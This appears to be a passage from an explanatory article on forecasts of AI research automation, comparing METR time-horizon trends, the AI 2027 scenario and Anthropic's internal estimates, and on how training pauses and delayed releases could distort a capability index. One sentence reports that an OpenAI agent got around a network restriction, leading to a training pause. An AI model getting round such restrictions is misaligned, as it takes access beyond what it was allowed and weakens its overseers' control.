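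The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put the doubling time of these horizons at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, so a lasting change of pace at Anthropic would fit the group's expectations better than Ord's. thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam uses OpenAI's task data and reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because he measures reliable success on real work.

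thezvi also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Todd's starting point is Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That is a short series, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A percentage that rises quickly through the middle of its range can also slow down well before it reaches 100, if the remaining tasks are the hardest ones.

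Forecasts depend heavily on the method used. In February 2026, for example, METR's Kwa published a simple eight-parameter model that predicts AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Most of the evidence from Anthropic was not yet available.

### How pauses could bend the curve

The index could also slow because companies choose to hold back. OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks in August 2026 and paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents got around a network restriction. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", AP reported.

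A two-week training pause has little effect by itself. At 15 points a year, it delays about 0.6 points of progress, which is too little to notice. A delayed release matters more. If the best model stays private for six months, the best public score can stay flat while the company's internal models gain 7 or 8 points. When the company releases a newer model, all of that progress appears at once and looks like a sudden acceleration.

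Longer pauses could slow research itself, particularly if companies also restrict the agents their researchers use. If the ECI then stayed flat in 2027, that would be consistent with both Ord's forecast and a deliberate slowdown. Dating each model by when the company's own staff first had access to it, as METR did at Anthropic, removes the effect of delayed releases. To account for the effect of slower research, outsiders would also need to know how long each company had stopped training and which tools its researchers could no longer use.
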